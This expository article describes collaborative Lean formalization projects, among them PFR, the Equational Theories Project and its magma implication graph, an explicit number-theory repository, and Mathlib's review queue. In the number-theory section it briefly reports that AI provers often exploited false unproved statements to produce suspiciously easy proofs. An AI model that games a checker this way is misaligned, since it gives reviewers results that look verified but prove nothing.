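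The volunteers spent much of the first week building a framework for entropy. Dillies (2023) reported in *Entropy* that by the first evening most of the basic lemmas were stated and many had been proved. Two days later Heather Macbeth looked in Mathlib for the equality case of Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages, couldn't find it, and had to prove it herself. Rémy Degenne tried a more general definition that covers both ordinary entropy and conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable remains once you know another. He had said he wouldn't bother, but changed his mind when a proof about conditional entropy turned out to need something very similar.

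On 20 November about half the graph was green. Dillies cautioned that this exaggerated the progress, because every small entropy lemma counted as an entry. Tao replied that many of the later theorems needed only half a dozen entropy lemmas and some algebra. Events over the following week suggest he was right. By 23 November, according to Tao's thread *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), only 15 tasks in the project had no volunteer. Tao divided one large estimate into six smaller claims that beginners could try. He wrote that he was racing to keep the plan up to date without doing any coding himself.

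By 29 November the project had more volunteers than tasks. Tao suggested a small lemma connecting the theorem to the form used in other papers, and a volunteer submitted a proof 46 minutes later.

The project made Tao value planning more. In another post, Tao (2023) judged planning as important as the formalization and thought a larger project would need a sizeable group to plan it. One person could write the PFR blueprint, mostly in advance, because the proof was short and elementary.

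Extending PFR took much longer. In *New PFR bounds, outstanding tasks V1* (May 2024), Tao presented a 46-entry plan for extending the theorem to a wider class of groups. A year later, in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (2025), he reported that this was about half done, with 18 uses of `sorry` remaining. Gouëzel had meanwhile completed another goal, lowering the exponent in the original theorem from 11 to 9. Three weeks would be an optimistic estimate for another project, even one with the same organizer and an existing library of entropy lemmas.

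### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers checked Scholze's proof, had no task lists like Tao's. Kevin Buzzard recalled in *New version of "outstanding tasks"* that participants mostly decided what to do next by talking to each other. He found Tao's lists very useful and was watching closely because he planned to start formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. A public list matters more when a project wants newcomers who don't know whom to ask.

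The experiment also needed more evidence that its main theorem was stated correctly. Its volunteers kept a folder of examples showing that the definitions in the theorem had the properties a mathematician would expect. Floris van Doorn pointed out in *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0* that definitions used only inside the proof don't need to be checked this way. PFR's statement used only one definition that wasn't in Mathlib, and Tao soon wrote a version without it.

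### Where splitting fails

`sorry` can stand in for a missing proof, but volunteers still have to wait for definitions. On 22 November the PFR volunteers couldn't work on a bound for conditional Ruzsa distance because Lean had no definition of that distance yet. Two more tasks needed a definition of conditional independence, which the blueprint wrongly showed as finished. Tao added the definition of conditional independence on 24 November and completed one of the two tasks the same day.

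A project can sometimes start before a definition is written. Tao suggested that volunteers could assume a few lemmas about Ruzsa distance and work from those. The eventual definition might not satisfy every assumed lemma, and then somebody would have to redo the work that used the ones that failed.

Changing a definition after people have used it can break many proofs at once. The slides of *The Equational Theories Project* therefore advise contributors to discuss the main definitions at length and agree on them early. They add that a formal project can be easier to rework than an informal one. One reason is that Lean reports which proofs no longer compile, whereas the author of a paper has to find the affected arguments by reading.

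Even a small change to a lemma can cause this trouble. The blueprint states that the Ruzsa distance between any two of its random variables is never negative. The Lean version, in the PFR project's *PFR.ForMathlib.Entropy.RuzsaDist*, also requires both variables to be measurable, a technical condition, and to take only finitely many values. Tao had warned volunteers that they might need to add such assumptions and then check every result that used the lemma. This happened with the triangle inequality, which says that the Ruzsa distance from *X* to *Z* is at most the distance from *X* to *Y* plus the distance from *Y* to *Z*. The pull request that proved it, *Prove rdist_triangle*, changed the assumptions slightly, and another file that used the inequality stopped compiling.

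Long chains of results can leave most volunteers with nothing to do. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, each of which uses the one before. If the organizer can state all ten in advance, ten people can prove them at once. But if each lemma describes an object that the previous proof constructs, or a bound that nobody knows until that proof is finished, only one person can work at a time. When Tao announced the 46 entries of May 2024, only a small portion of the argument was ready for volunteers.

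A provisional statement can sometimes let contributors prove a lemma before the result it depends on has a final form. One of the last PFR lemmas relied on an inequality that Dillies and Bhavik Mehta were still trying to prove, and nobody had yet written its exact form in Lean. On 27 November Tao wrote a provisional version and asked them whether they expected to prove something like it. Van Doorn adjusted the wording and used it to finish the lemma while Dillies and Mehta were still working on the inequality.

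Volunteers can work without understanding the whole proof, but they also need to be able to ask someone who does. Ben Eltschig got stuck on an inequality that he thought his part of the proof required. About two hours later, Tao explained that the bound Eltschig needed came from another lemma in the blueprint.

### Linked estimates about prime numbers

Some theorems contain numbers that researchers keep improving. *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes a project that Tao began in 2025 for explicit analytic number theory, a field with many such theorems. The field puts exact limits on the errors in estimates about primes. For example, the sum of the natural logarithms of all the primes up to *x* is close to *x*. Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky proved in 2022 that the error in this estimate is at most about 0.00006 per cent of *x* whenever *x* is larger than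 roughly ten trillion.

Results like this one depend on each other in layers. Mathematicians first limit where the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, can equal zero. From those limits they derive bounds on certain sums over primes, then bounds on quantities such as the gaps between primes, and finally applications. Another of the 2022 bounds contains the number 5.5666305, which comes from a 2015 result about the zeta function. If somebody improves the 2015 result, the 2022 bound remains true but doesn't get sharper until somebody reworks its proof with the new number. An error in the 2015 result could invalidate every later paper that relied on it.

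Tao wants to combine these papers in one Lean repository that works like a spreadsheet. A researcher would enter a better bound, and within hours or days software would update the results that use it. This is still a goal. So far, dozens of contributors have formalized some of the results and added many others as statements without proofs. Three of Tao's students are developing AI tools that adapt existing proofs to new numbers. The tools work well when the numbers change only slightly, but they take several hours for each update and may not find the best bound.

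Many published tables turned out to be wrong in the last digit because of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. The project therefore weakens each bound by a safety margin, such as 1 per cent, which grows slowly from one layer to the next. If a table gives an upper bound of 2.000, later results might use 2.020, so they remain valid even if the correct bound is 2.001.

One application concerns the least common multiple of the first *n* whole numbers. A number is "highly abundant" if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. This least common multiple is highly abundant only when *n* is at most 70 or lies in one of three short ranges, the last of which ends at 172. The proof uses computer calculations for *n* below 896,932 and estimates about primes for the rest. Lean has checked all of it except one estimate, which the project takes from a 2018 paper by Dusart.

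Unproved statements are riskier here than they were in PFR. The PFR volunteers had to replace every `sorry` behind their main theorem, so a false lemma would eventually have stopped them. The number theory project may keep a published result as an unproved statement for years, and if the statement is false, anyone can use it to prove anything, as AI provers often did. According to Tao, reviewers usually noticed immediately that a proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they became suspicious only when later, difficult results were also easy to prove. The contributors have used AI tools to search the whole repository for false statements, with reasonable success, but the searches were far from complete.

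## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million questions settled by volunteers

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project on 25 September 2024 to answer 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions in algebra. The PFR volunteers had divided up a finished proof, but this project started with only a plan. More than fifty people contributed, and they finished the list on 14 April 2025, with every answer proved in Lean. Programs found the great majority of the answers within ten days. The few that people had to work out themselves took another six months.

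### Magmas, laws and implications

A magma is a set with an operation, written $\diamond$, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation needs no other properties. The integers with subtraction form a magma. Rock, paper and scissors also form one if $x \diamond y$ is the winner when $x$ plays $y$, and $x \diamond x$ is $x$.

An equational law is an equation that must hold whichever elements replace its letters. The commutative law is $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$, and the associative law is $x \diamond (y \diamond z) = (x \diamond y) \diamond z$. In rock, paper, scissors, where $x \diamond y$ is the winner between $x$ and $y$, the commutative law holds because the winner doesn't depend on which is named first. The associative law fails, because scissors wins if rock plays paper and the winner plays scissors, but rock wins if it plays the winner of paper against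 scissors.

One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A single magma can refute an implication. The children's game, for example, is commutative but not associative, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law. A proof of an implication, however, has to cover every magma, including the infinite ones.

The project studied all the laws that use the operation at most four times, counting two laws as the same if they differ only in the names of their variables or in which side comes first. Two laws don't use the operation at all. These are $x = x$, which is always true, and $x = y$, which holds only if the magma has at most one element. Five use it once: $x = x \diamond x$, $x = x \diamond y$, $x = y \diamond x$, $x = y \diamond y$ and $x = y \diamond z$. Another 39 use it twice, 364 three times and 4,284 four times, for a total of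 4,694 laws. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications. The implication graph is the complete record of which laws imply which.

*The Equational Theories Project* traces the idea to a question posted on the website MathOverflow in July 2023, which was whether any other law lies between the constant law, $x \diamond y = z \diamond w$, and the associative law. The constant law implies the associative law because it makes all products equal.

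No computer program can settle every question of this type, because the general problem is undecidable. Garrett Birkhoff proved that if one law implies another, a finite series of substitutions using the first law turns one side of the second into the other. A long enough search will therefore find a proof of any true implication. If the implication is false, the same search may run forever, and someone has to find a counterexample.

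### A refutation and a proof by hand

Law 1286 in the project's numbering is

$$x = y \diamond (((x \diamond y) \diamond x) \diamond y)$$

and law 3, the idempotent law, is $x = x \diamond x$. To show that law 1286 does not imply law 3, take the numbers from 0 to 10, do all arithmetic modulo 11 (keep only the remainder after dividing by 11), and let $x \diamond y = x + 7y$. Working outwards from the innermost bracket of law 1286 gives

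$$
\begin{aligned}
(x \diamond y) \diamond x &= (x + 7y) + 7x = 8x + 7y\\
((x \diamond y) \diamond x) \diamond y &= (8x + 7y) + 7y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y\\
y \diamond (((x \diamond y) \diamond x) \diamond y) &= y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y = x
\end{aligned}
$$

because 56 leaves remainder 1 and 22 leaves remainder 0. Law 1286 therefore holds for all $x$ and $y$. But $1 \diamond 1 = 1 + 7 = 8$, which isn't 1, so the idempotent law fails.

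A computer can find the numbers 1 and 7 by routine search. Substituting $x \diamond y = ax + by$ into law 1286 gives two conditions on the coefficients, $a^3b + ab^2 = 1$ and $a + a^2b^2 + b^2 = 0$. A computer can try all 121 pairs modulo 11 in an instant and then move on to another prime. Participants found many of their counterexamples this way.

For a true implication, start with law 14, $x = y \diamond (x \diamond y)$. Since it holds for all elements, we can put $y$ in place of $x$ and $x \diamond y$ in place of $y$:

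$$y = (x \diamond y) \diamond (y \diamond (x \diamond y))$$

The bracket on the right equals $x$, again by law 14, which leaves $y = (x \diamond y) \diamond x$. Exchanging the letters gives $x = (y \diamond x) \diamond y$, which is law 14 with the order of each product reversed.

### From 22 million questions to 600,000 theorems

Reversing the order of every product in a valid proof gives another valid proof, so the last proof also establishes that the backwards law implies law 14. The project's participants called this symmetry duality, and it applies to every pair of laws.

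Transitivity, the chaining of one implication to the next, saves far more work. It also settles non-implications. If law A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, since otherwise A would too. Lean could not have compiled 22 million separate theorems in any reasonable time, but after using both shortcuts, the participants had to prove only 10,657 implications (about 0.13 per cent of the true ones) and 586,925 non-implications in Lean.

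A single magma can also refute many implications at once. Suppose a magma satisfies 100 of the laws and violates the other 4,594. Then none of the 100 implies any of the 4,594, so 4,694 checks refute 459,400 implications. A special Lean command recorded each such group of non-implications as one theorem.

There are about 4.3 billion ways to fill in the multiplication table of a magma with two, three or four elements. Participants tried them all, which took 165 hours of processor time, and kept 524 magmas that between them refute 13,632,566 implications. *The Equational Theories Project* gives this as 96.3 per cent of the false implications, but the paper's own totals give 98.4 per cent. Magmas with five elements have some 300 quadrillion possible tables, too many to search exhaustively. Trying random five-element tables didn't help much, because a random table satisfies very few laws.

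Small tables could not have refuted the implication from law 1286 to the idempotent law, because the smallest magma with more than one element that satisfies law 1286 has seven elements. The one-element magma satisfies every law, so it cannot refute any implication.

### What the automated provers did

Most of the proofs of true implications came from automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof without human help. The participants mainly used Vampire and Prover9. Such provers are older and more specialized than language models, which contributed little to the proofs.

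Vampire's proof that law 999 implies law 86 shows how these programs work. The two laws are

$$x = y \diamond ((z \diamond w) \diamond (y \diamond x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = y \diamond (z \diamond (y \diamond x))$$

Vampire starts from the assumptions that law 999 holds and that law 86 fails for some particular elements, then combines the known equations until it reaches a contradiction. Here it combines law 999 with itself. The law equates an arbitrary element $x$ with a product, so every element is a product of two elements. The product $z \diamond w$ inside the law can therefore be any element, and replacing it with a single letter gives law 86.

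Automated provers are large programs and can have bugs, so the participants wrote scripts that translated each step of a prover's output into Lean. Lean's kernel then checked the result.

The true implications in the graph were easy for machines to prove. With default settings, Prover9 can find every consequence of each law on the list in at most a second, except for two laws and their reversals. These consequences include some implications that mathematicians had considered difficult. Law 1689, $x = (y \diamond x) \diamond ((x \diamond z) \diamond z)$, implies $x = y$, but every known proof was computer-generated until the participants rewrote one so that people could follow it.

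Yakov Pechersky asked on the third day whether brute force would teach anybody anything. Tao answered that, if he had to choose, he would take a good way of organizing contributors over a complete graph that nobody could explain, though he thought the project could have both. The participants later acknowledged that by running the provers so early, they may have missed implications with interesting human proofs.

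### Ten days and six months

In *Thoughts and impressions thread*, Tao (2024) kept a daily log of the project and asked others to add to it while their memories were fresh. Amir Livne Bar-on wrote there that he saw the announcement a few hours after it appeared and made the list of laws because, to his surprise, nobody else had. A day later, switching just eleven laws to the new numbering introduced a lot of typing errors, and Tao was glad he had done it before the project grew larger.

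On 27 September Nicholas Carlini posted that he had generated 19,000 Lean proofs. Less than 90 minutes later he had 54,000. The examples he posted were simple proofs that only substituted suitable letters into the starting law. Tao, who had thought three weeks was fast for PFR, called the new pace "an insane additional level of speed."

| Date | State of the implication graph |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | About 3 million implications open, counting equivalent laws once |
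| 3 October | About 95 per cent proved or conjectured |
| 4 October | About 87 per cent verified |
| 5 October | 99.866 per cent complete, after a large run of Vampire |
| 12 October | 761 implications open |
| 14 October | 364 open by the evening |
| 14 April 2025 | None open |

On 3 October the participants briefly believed that they had reached 99.958 per cent, but this was a reporting error.

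By then nobody was finding new true implications, and on 7 October Daniel Weber conjectured that all the unsettled ones were false. Zoltan Kocsis doubted this, partly because he had spent several days trying without success to refute some possible consequences of law 65, $x = y \diamond (x \diamond (y \diamond x))$. His doubts drew others to the problem. Joseph Myers, Pace Nielsen, Will Sawin, Weber and Tao worked on it together until Tao built a magma that settled it, and their methods became the standard way to attack the remaining cases. Kocsis wrote that watching them was impressive, and slightly regretted not joining in.

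On 14 October Tao invited people to bet on how the graph would turn out. He hoped for "mathematics from Mars", a deep true implication that ordinary mathematics had missed. Mario Carneiro expected that every true implication would be easy to prove and that nobody would be able to refute a few of the false ones. The counts of true implications that Tao posted that day add up to 8,178,279, the same as the final total, so the project found no implication of the kind he hoped for. Volunteers also refuted every false implication, at least when infinite magmas were allowed as counterexamples.

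### Counterexamples that have to be infinite

Some false implications have no finite counterexample, however large a table you are willing to search. Take the integers and let $x \diamond y$ be the number one step from $x$ in the direction away from $y$, with $x \diamond x = x$. So $3 \diamond 5 = 2$ and $2 \diamond 1 = 3$. This magma satisfies law 1648,

$$x = (x \diamond y) \diamond ((x \diamond y) \diamond y)$$

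With $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, for instance, $x \diamond y$ is 2, then $2 \diamond 5$ is 1, and $2 \diamond 1$ is 3 again. The magma violates law 206,

$$x = (x \diamond (x \diamond y)) \diamond y$$

If $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, then $0 \diamond 1 = -1$, $0 \diamond -1 = 1$, and $1 \diamond 1 = 1$, which is not 0.

In a finite magma, however, law 1648 does imply law 206. Law 1648 expresses $x$ in terms of $x \diamond y$ and $y$, so for a fixed $y$, different choices of $x$ give different products $x \diamond y$. If the magma is finite, these products include every element, so any $x$ equals $z \diamond y$ for some $z$. Applying law 1648 to $z$ gives $z = x \diamond (x \diamond y)$, and so $x = z \diamond y = (x \diamond (x \diamond y)) \diamond y$, which is law 206. The argument fails for the integers because the products don't include every integer. For example, no $z$ satisfies $z \diamond 1 = 0$.

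The participants therefore made a second graph, for finite magmas only. They found 820 implications that hold in every finite magma but not in every infinite one.

Many of the later infinite counterexamples came from a greedy construction, which fills in an endless multiplication table one entry at a time. Suppose we want a magma that satisfies law 73, $x = y \diamond (y \diamond (x \diamond y))$, and violates law 4380, $x \diamond (x \diamond x) = (x \diamond x) \diamond x$. We begin with four entries:

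$$0 \diamond 0 = 1, \quad 0 \diamond 1 = 2, \quad 0 \diamond 2 = 0, \quad 1 \diamond 0 = 3$$

These entries already violate law 4380, since $0 \diamond (0 \diamond 0)$ is 2 and $(0 \diamond 0) \diamond 0$ is 3, and nothing we add later can change that. We only have to fill in the other entries without breaking law 73.

To fill a blank entry $a \diamond b$, we use a number $c$ that has not appeared before. This may force one more entry. If $b$ is already $d \diamond a$ for some $d$, then law 73 requires $d = a \diamond (a \diamond (d \diamond a))$, which is $a \diamond c$, so we set $a \diamond c = d$. If $b$ were also $e \diamond a$ for a different number $e$, then $a \diamond c$ would need two values. To prevent this, we require that $x \diamond y$ and $z \diamond y$ are never equal unless $x$ and $z$ are. We also require that $x \diamond y$ is never $y$, which avoids an awkward special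 case. New numbers don't break either rule, so we can continue forever and eventually fill every blank.

The hard part is choosing the rules. If there are too few, two entries eventually conflict, and if there are too many, the rules may imply the law that the magma is supposed to violate. Participants tested their guesses with automated provers. They dropped a guess if a prover could derive the unwanted law from the proposed rules, and considered the rules probably safe if the prover failed to derive it after a long search.

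People were bad at checking the finished constructions. *The Equational Theories Project* describes the case analysis as highly prone to error, with special cases that were easy to overlook, and credits the automated provers and Lean with exposing important gaps, some of which required major changes to the rules. In this part of the project, the experts needed Lean to check their own proofs as well as work from strangers.

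### The last few dozen cases

Perhaps two dozen of the non-implications needed a construction of their own. Some of these were easier than they first looked. To show that law 1518, $x = (y \diamond y) \diamond (x \diamond (y \diamond x))$, does not imply law 47, $x = x \diamond (x \diamond (x \diamond x))$, participants constructed a magma with 232 elements, but they later learned that 15 elements are enough.

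They had missed the smaller magma because they didn't yet know how to use Mace4, a program that searches for finite magmas, effectively. Given only the two laws, Mace4 had not finished searching the eleven-element tables after seven hours. When they also gave it the fact that $(y \diamond y) \diamond x$ takes a different value for each $x$, which law 1518 forces in a finite magma, it finished in under five minutes. Adding one more consequence, $(x \diamond x) \diamond x = x \diamond x$, cut this to less than a second.

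The hardest case was whether law 1729 implies law 817:

$$x = (y \diamond y) \diamond ((y \diamond x) \diamond y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = x \diamond ((x \diamond x) \diamond (x \diamond x))$$

It does not, but proving this and formalizing the proof took several months. Squares, the elements of the form $y \diamond y$, play a special part in law 1729, so the participants constructed them first. They chose a simple magma to serve as the set of squares and added a second set of elements around it. They then decided which square each new element would have, then all the products of a new element with a square, and finally the products of two new elements. Several of these stages used versions of the greedy construction.

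The written plan and the Lean code went through several rounds of revision together, and several contributors wrote the final proof, which has just over 4,000 lines. Formalizing this one refutation was as large a project as an ordinary formalization, with a blueprint and a division of labour, while most answers in the Equational Theories Project needed no human attention.

### What the graph contains

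Of the 22,033,636 pairs of laws, including each law paired with itself, 8,178,279 (37.12 per cent) are true implications. About 86 per cent of these come from the 1,496 laws equivalent to $x = y$. A magma that satisfies such a law has only one element, and a one-element magma satisfies every law, so each of the 1,496 implies all 4,694 laws. Of the possible implications from the other 3,198 laws, fewer than one in twelve are true.

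Many of these laws are easy to recognize. If $x$ stands alone on one side and does not occur on the other, as in $x = y \diamond z$, then any two elements equal the same product and therefore each other.

The laws fall into 1,415 classes, with two laws in the same class if each implies the other. The longest chain in which each law implies the next, with no two equivalent, has length 15.

Some of the methods may stay useful for longer than the graph itself. One of them, which the participants call magma cohomology, starts with a magma that satisfies both of the laws being compared and adds a second coordinate to each element. The first coordinates combine as before, while the second coordinates get an extra term that depends on the first coordinates. The enlarged magma satisfies a law exactly when the extra term solves certain linear equations, so a computer can search for a term that preserves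 one law and breaks the other. This gave a finite proof that law 1110 does not imply law 1629.

The participants also noticed that every finite magma they found satisfying law 1485, $x = (y \diamond x) \diamond (x \diamond (z \diamond y))$, had either $n^2$ or $2n^2$ elements for some whole number $n$. They have not proved that this always happens.

A side project looked for single laws that describe groups, where the operation $x \diamond y$ means $x$ divided by $y$. Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann found such a law in 1952. It uses the operation eight times, and there are 298,012,537 laws of that length or shorter. Simple tests reduced these to 213 candidates, all using the operation eight times. Prover9 showed that 179 do describe groups. Another 21 do so at least among finite magmas, and 13 were still undecided in December 2025. Lean had not yet checked these results.

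With the main graph nearly complete, the participants trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another from the text of the two laws alone. It was right 99.7 per cent of the time, and a version trained on only 1 per cent of the answers was right 99.3 per cent of the time. Nobody knows quite why the networks did so well, and even the better one was wrong about some 66,000 implications. It could still help with the 57,882 laws that use the operation five times, by suggesting whether to look first for a proof or for a counterexample.

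### What Lean did not check and what stayed open

Lean has checked roughly 600,000 of the answers, but not the separate program that derives the other 21 million from them. In October 2024 Vlad Tsyrklevich and Joachim Breitner discussed a final theorem that could close this gap. The theorem would list the laws that each law implies and the laws that it doesn't, and Lean would check that the two lists don't overlap and together contain all 4,694 laws. Nobody had done this by December 2025, so the claim that Lean has verified all 22 million answers is slightly too strong.

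The finite graph had one gap when the project's paper appeared in December 2025. Law 677 is

$$x = y \diamond (x \diamond ((y \diamond x) \diamond y))$$

and law 255 is $x = ((x \diamond x) \diamond x) \diamond x$. A greedy construction gives an infinite magma that satisfies law 677 and violates law 255, but the participants could not find a finite one or prove that none exists. By duality, the reversed pair, laws 2910 and 47, was open too. They tentatively conjectured that a finite counterexample exists. Finite magmas that satisfy law 677 are hard to come by, which rules out the method of starting from one and changing a few entries at random.

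More than once, the participants mistakenly thought they had proved this implication. They had typed a condition into Prover9 without specifying which variables ranged over all elements, so Prover9 interpreted it differently than they intended and proved the wrong statement. Translating the proofs into Lean would have exposed the mistake, provided that somebody had written the Lean statement correctly.

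### Programs that submit their own certificates

In 2026 a competition, the SAIR Mathematics Distillation Challenge, used the project's questions. In its second stage, teams submitted programs that received two laws and had to decide whether one implied the other. An answer earned credit only if it came with a certificate, a Lean proof of the implication or of a counterexample. The competition's software wrote the statement to be proved and then checked that the certificate proved it, so a program could not succeed by proving a different statement.

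*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes an entry that solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation but came sixth, so the evaluation was probably too easy to separate the best entries.

Rózsa tries its methods in a fixed order, starting with those that need the least computation. It looks for a counterexample among small tables, then for a proof that only substitutes letters into the given law, then for counterexamples among larger tables. It keeps alternating so that it doesn't spend too long looking for a proof of a false implication or a counterexample to a true one. It records every substitution so that it can write the Lean certificate as soon as it finds an answer. The certificate also has to be small enough for the competition's limits and quick enough for Lean to check, so Rózsa gives priority to counterexamples with short formulas over those that need large tables.

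In additional tests, the program proved many implications that follow from long chains of known ones. It had limited success when the only counterexamples were infinite, because Rózsa can try only one infinite magma and its reversal and cannot construct others. In the original project, people had to choose the rules for those constructions and could not fully automate the choice. Kissas also mentions work by Janota, Rawson and Schulz, whose software extracts counterexamples, some possibly infinite, from completed systems of rewriting rules. They certified 261 of these systems. The certificates show that the rules always reach a single final answer, but turning each certificate into a Lean proof that one law does not imply another would take a further step.

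## How contributions are claimed, reviewed, merged and credited

In the Equational Theories Project, scripts tracked who was working on which task, and Lean checked the submitted proofs. People still had to set the tasks, review the definitions and repair the scripts. Mathlib's maintainers also have to decide whether a correct proof belongs in a library that thousands of later proofs may use, and they have more proposals than they can review promptly.

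### PFR's list of tasks

Tao ran the PFR project from a series of threads on Zulip, the chat site where Lean users meet. Each thread listed the outstanding tasks. The first volunteer to ask for a task got it, and Tao wrote that person's name beside it. Volunteers could take their time, because nobody else would be working on the same task, and they could give back a task they couldn't finish. But Tao had to make every change to the list himself.

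Tao began the Equational Theories Project the same way. On its second day, Shreyas Srinivas suggested a task board like those software teams use, with a card for each task and a column for each stage. Two days later, Tao wrote in his log that updating the thread had been "becoming extraordinarily time-consuming", and he recommended the board to other Lean projects.

### From a chat message to a merged proof

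The board was on GitHub, the website that hosts the project's repository. *The Equational Theories Project* describes how a contribution moved through the system:

1. A contributor discussed an idea on Zulip or described it in an issue, GitHub's name for an entry in a project's list of things to do.
2. An organizer turned the idea into a task.
3. A volunteer claimed the task by commenting on it, and a script made sure that nobody else could claim it at the same time.
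4. The volunteer wrote the proof and submitted it as a pull request linked to the task.
5. Continuous integration compiled the project and ran lean4checker and lean4lean.
6. A maintainer reviewed the pull request and asked for any changes.
7. The maintainer merged it, and a script marked the task as complete.

Volunteers could give up a claim or replace a pull request at any point, and organizers could step in when something went wrong. The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem later adopted this system.

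The board could not show what remained to be proved. PFR's volunteers had a dependency graph for that, but nobody can draw one before a proof exists. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project instead tagged every Lean theorem that settled an implication, and scripts used the tags to work out which implications were still open. A separate keyword marked results proved on paper but not yet in Lean.

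First-come, first-served claiming favours people who work fast. Srinivas raised this on the second day, when volunteers were taking most tasks almost as soon as they appeared. Tao hoped that harder tasks would suit people who preferred to think for longer. Reserving a task for one person also matters less when a contributor arrives with 54,000 computer-generated proofs, as Nicholas Carlini did the following day.

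### What the maintainers did

*The Equational Theories Project* compares the project's maintainers to the principal investigator and senior postdocs of a large experiment. The maintainers needed to understand the mathematics well enough to make technical decisions, but spent most of their time organizing other people's work.

| Maintainers' work | Why Lean could not do it |
|---|---|
| Setting tasks and welcoming newcomers | Lean checks proofs but doesn't choose what to prove |
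| Reviewing definitions and theorem statements | Lean accepts a well-formed definition even if it has the wrong meaning |
| Repairing scripts and websites | Nobody had written formal proofs that these programs were correct |
| Helping contributors who got stuck | Lean shows where a proof fails, but often not which idea would fix it |
| Making proofs less likely to break | Lean checks a proof against the current library, not a future version |

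On 15 April 2025, the day after participants completed the main graph, Mario Carneiro used a script to explain why the law $x = y$ implies itself, and it reported a contradiction. The project had two correct theorems about law 374794, which comes from a longer list of laws. One was that the law implies $x = y$ in every finite magma, and the other was that some infinite magma satisfies the law but not $x = y$. Lean had checked both theorems but not the program that combined them. In his thread *Writing the paper* (2025), Tao asked whether the script had mixed up finite and general implications, and its output suggests that it had.

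A proof that will break later is harder to notice because it works when the contributor submits it. Suppose a proof uses `simp`, a tactic that simplifies an expression with whatever rules the library has marked for it. The result is 2*m* + 2*n* = *k*, and the next command rewrites 2*m* + 2*n* as 2(*m* + *n*). If somebody later marks that rewriting rule for `simp`, the tactic will produce 2(*m* + *n*) = *k* itself. The next command then has no 2*m* + 2*n* to rewrite, so the proof fails even though the theorem is still true. Maintainers therefore asked contributors to replace `simp` in the middle of a proof with `simp only`, which uses a fixed list of rules.

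Contributors had to share some conventions that mathematicians would normally choose for themselves. On the sixth day Tao spent much of his time on conventions such as which symbol to use for the magma operation and which way to order the laws. He settled several by polling participants on Zulip, partly so that they would feel they had a say. These choices don't affect the mathematics, but changing one later would mean editing many files.

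### What the organizers regretted

The organizers concluded that they had started with too few maintainers and should have set up a team before announcing the project. Reviews suffered, and some poor choices became hard to undo.

The initial list of laws was in a single Lean file. On the third day, Vlad Tsyrklevich complained that his computer took a minute to load the 4,700 definitions, which slowed his search for implications.

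Contributors also developed a theory of free magmas, which consist of all the expressions you can write with a given set of letters and the operation, before they discovered that Mathlib already had one. By then they didn't think rewriting their code was worthwhile. Mathlib's definition of a set with a multiplication would also have worked for magmas, but the project chose to define its own because some constructions needed a magma operation alongside an ordinary multiplication.

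A second theory of free magmas does little harm in a project that will end, but when a permanent library has two versions of a concept, later users have to choose between them or prove that they agree.

### Mathlib's review queue

Anyone may comment on a Mathlib pull request. Reviewers, who are experienced contributors appointed by the maintainers, can recommend merging it, and a maintainer then makes the final decision. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reports that there were 49 reviewers and 28 maintainers in January 2025. Reviewers had recommended 1,659 of the 4,986 merged pull requests that Rothgang counted, so maintainers handled about two thirds without a reviewer's recommendation.

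After a maintainer approves a pull request, a program called bors tests it again by compiling it together with other approved changes before updating the main version of the library. This catches changes that compile separately but would break the library together, such as when one contributor renames a lemma while another uses it under its old name.

The number of open Mathlib pull requests nearly doubled in a year. The *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* listed 1,065 in September 2024, and the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* gives just under 2,000 for September 2025. Many of these were waiting for changes from their authors or for another pull request they depended on, not for a reviewer. The Mathlib Initiative, a programme that supports the library, put the actual backlog at about 300 in its plan for the year from October 2025, with a median wait of around two weeks.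 It called the queue the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth.

The queue was a problem before AI tools added to it. In July 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, the maintainers were promising a long-term solution to what Commelin (2022) called a "queue crisis" in *PSA*.

The Mathlib Initiative planned to pay research mathematicians to sort and review pull requests. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* describes the donation behind the programme. The Initiative aimed, by September 2026, to complete 90 per cent of review rounds in less than a week. The target applies to each round separately, so a pull request that needs five rounds could wait almost five weeks for reviewers even if every round met the target, plus the time its author spends on revisions.

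Mathlib's maintainers have also tried to save reviewers' time with automated tools and labels. Programs called linters check code for common faults, such as bad formatting, unused assumptions and proofs that later changes are likely to break. Another program suggests reviewers according to their expertise. Authors can label a pull request "easy", but generally only if it changes no more than 25 lines and doesn't change any existing definition or theorem statement, since other proofs may rely on them.

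### Why a library needs more review than a theorem

Once somebody has proved that law 1729 does not imply law 817, most people will never need to read the proof, so it can be long and badly organized as long as Lean accepts it. Mathlib's contents, however, have to be easy to find, general enough to reuse, and compatible with the rest of the library. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) gives the example of marking lemmas correctly for the simplifier, which a human reviewer usually has to check.

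Even experts can choose a correct definition that causes trouble years later. Baanen and colleagues describe how Mathlib used to define structures that combine an algebraic operation with an order, such as the whole numbers with addition and "less than or equal to". Each combination of a kind of algebra with a kind of order had its own definition, so the definitions multiplied. When Lean looked for a fact about the algebra alone, it also searched the definitions that involved an order.

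Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the order in the definitions. This reduced the time Lean spent on such searches by 20 per cent and sped up compilation of the whole library by 6 per cent. The old definitions described the same mathematics, so Lean's kernel had accepted them too.

Contributors often have to revise code that already compiles. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) identifies 3,687 merged pull requests with an earlier version that had passed the build checks. The true number may be higher because the build-check records are incomplete. Some revisions may have been trivial, so the figure doesn't measure how much work reviewers demanded.

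### The cost of keeping proofs working

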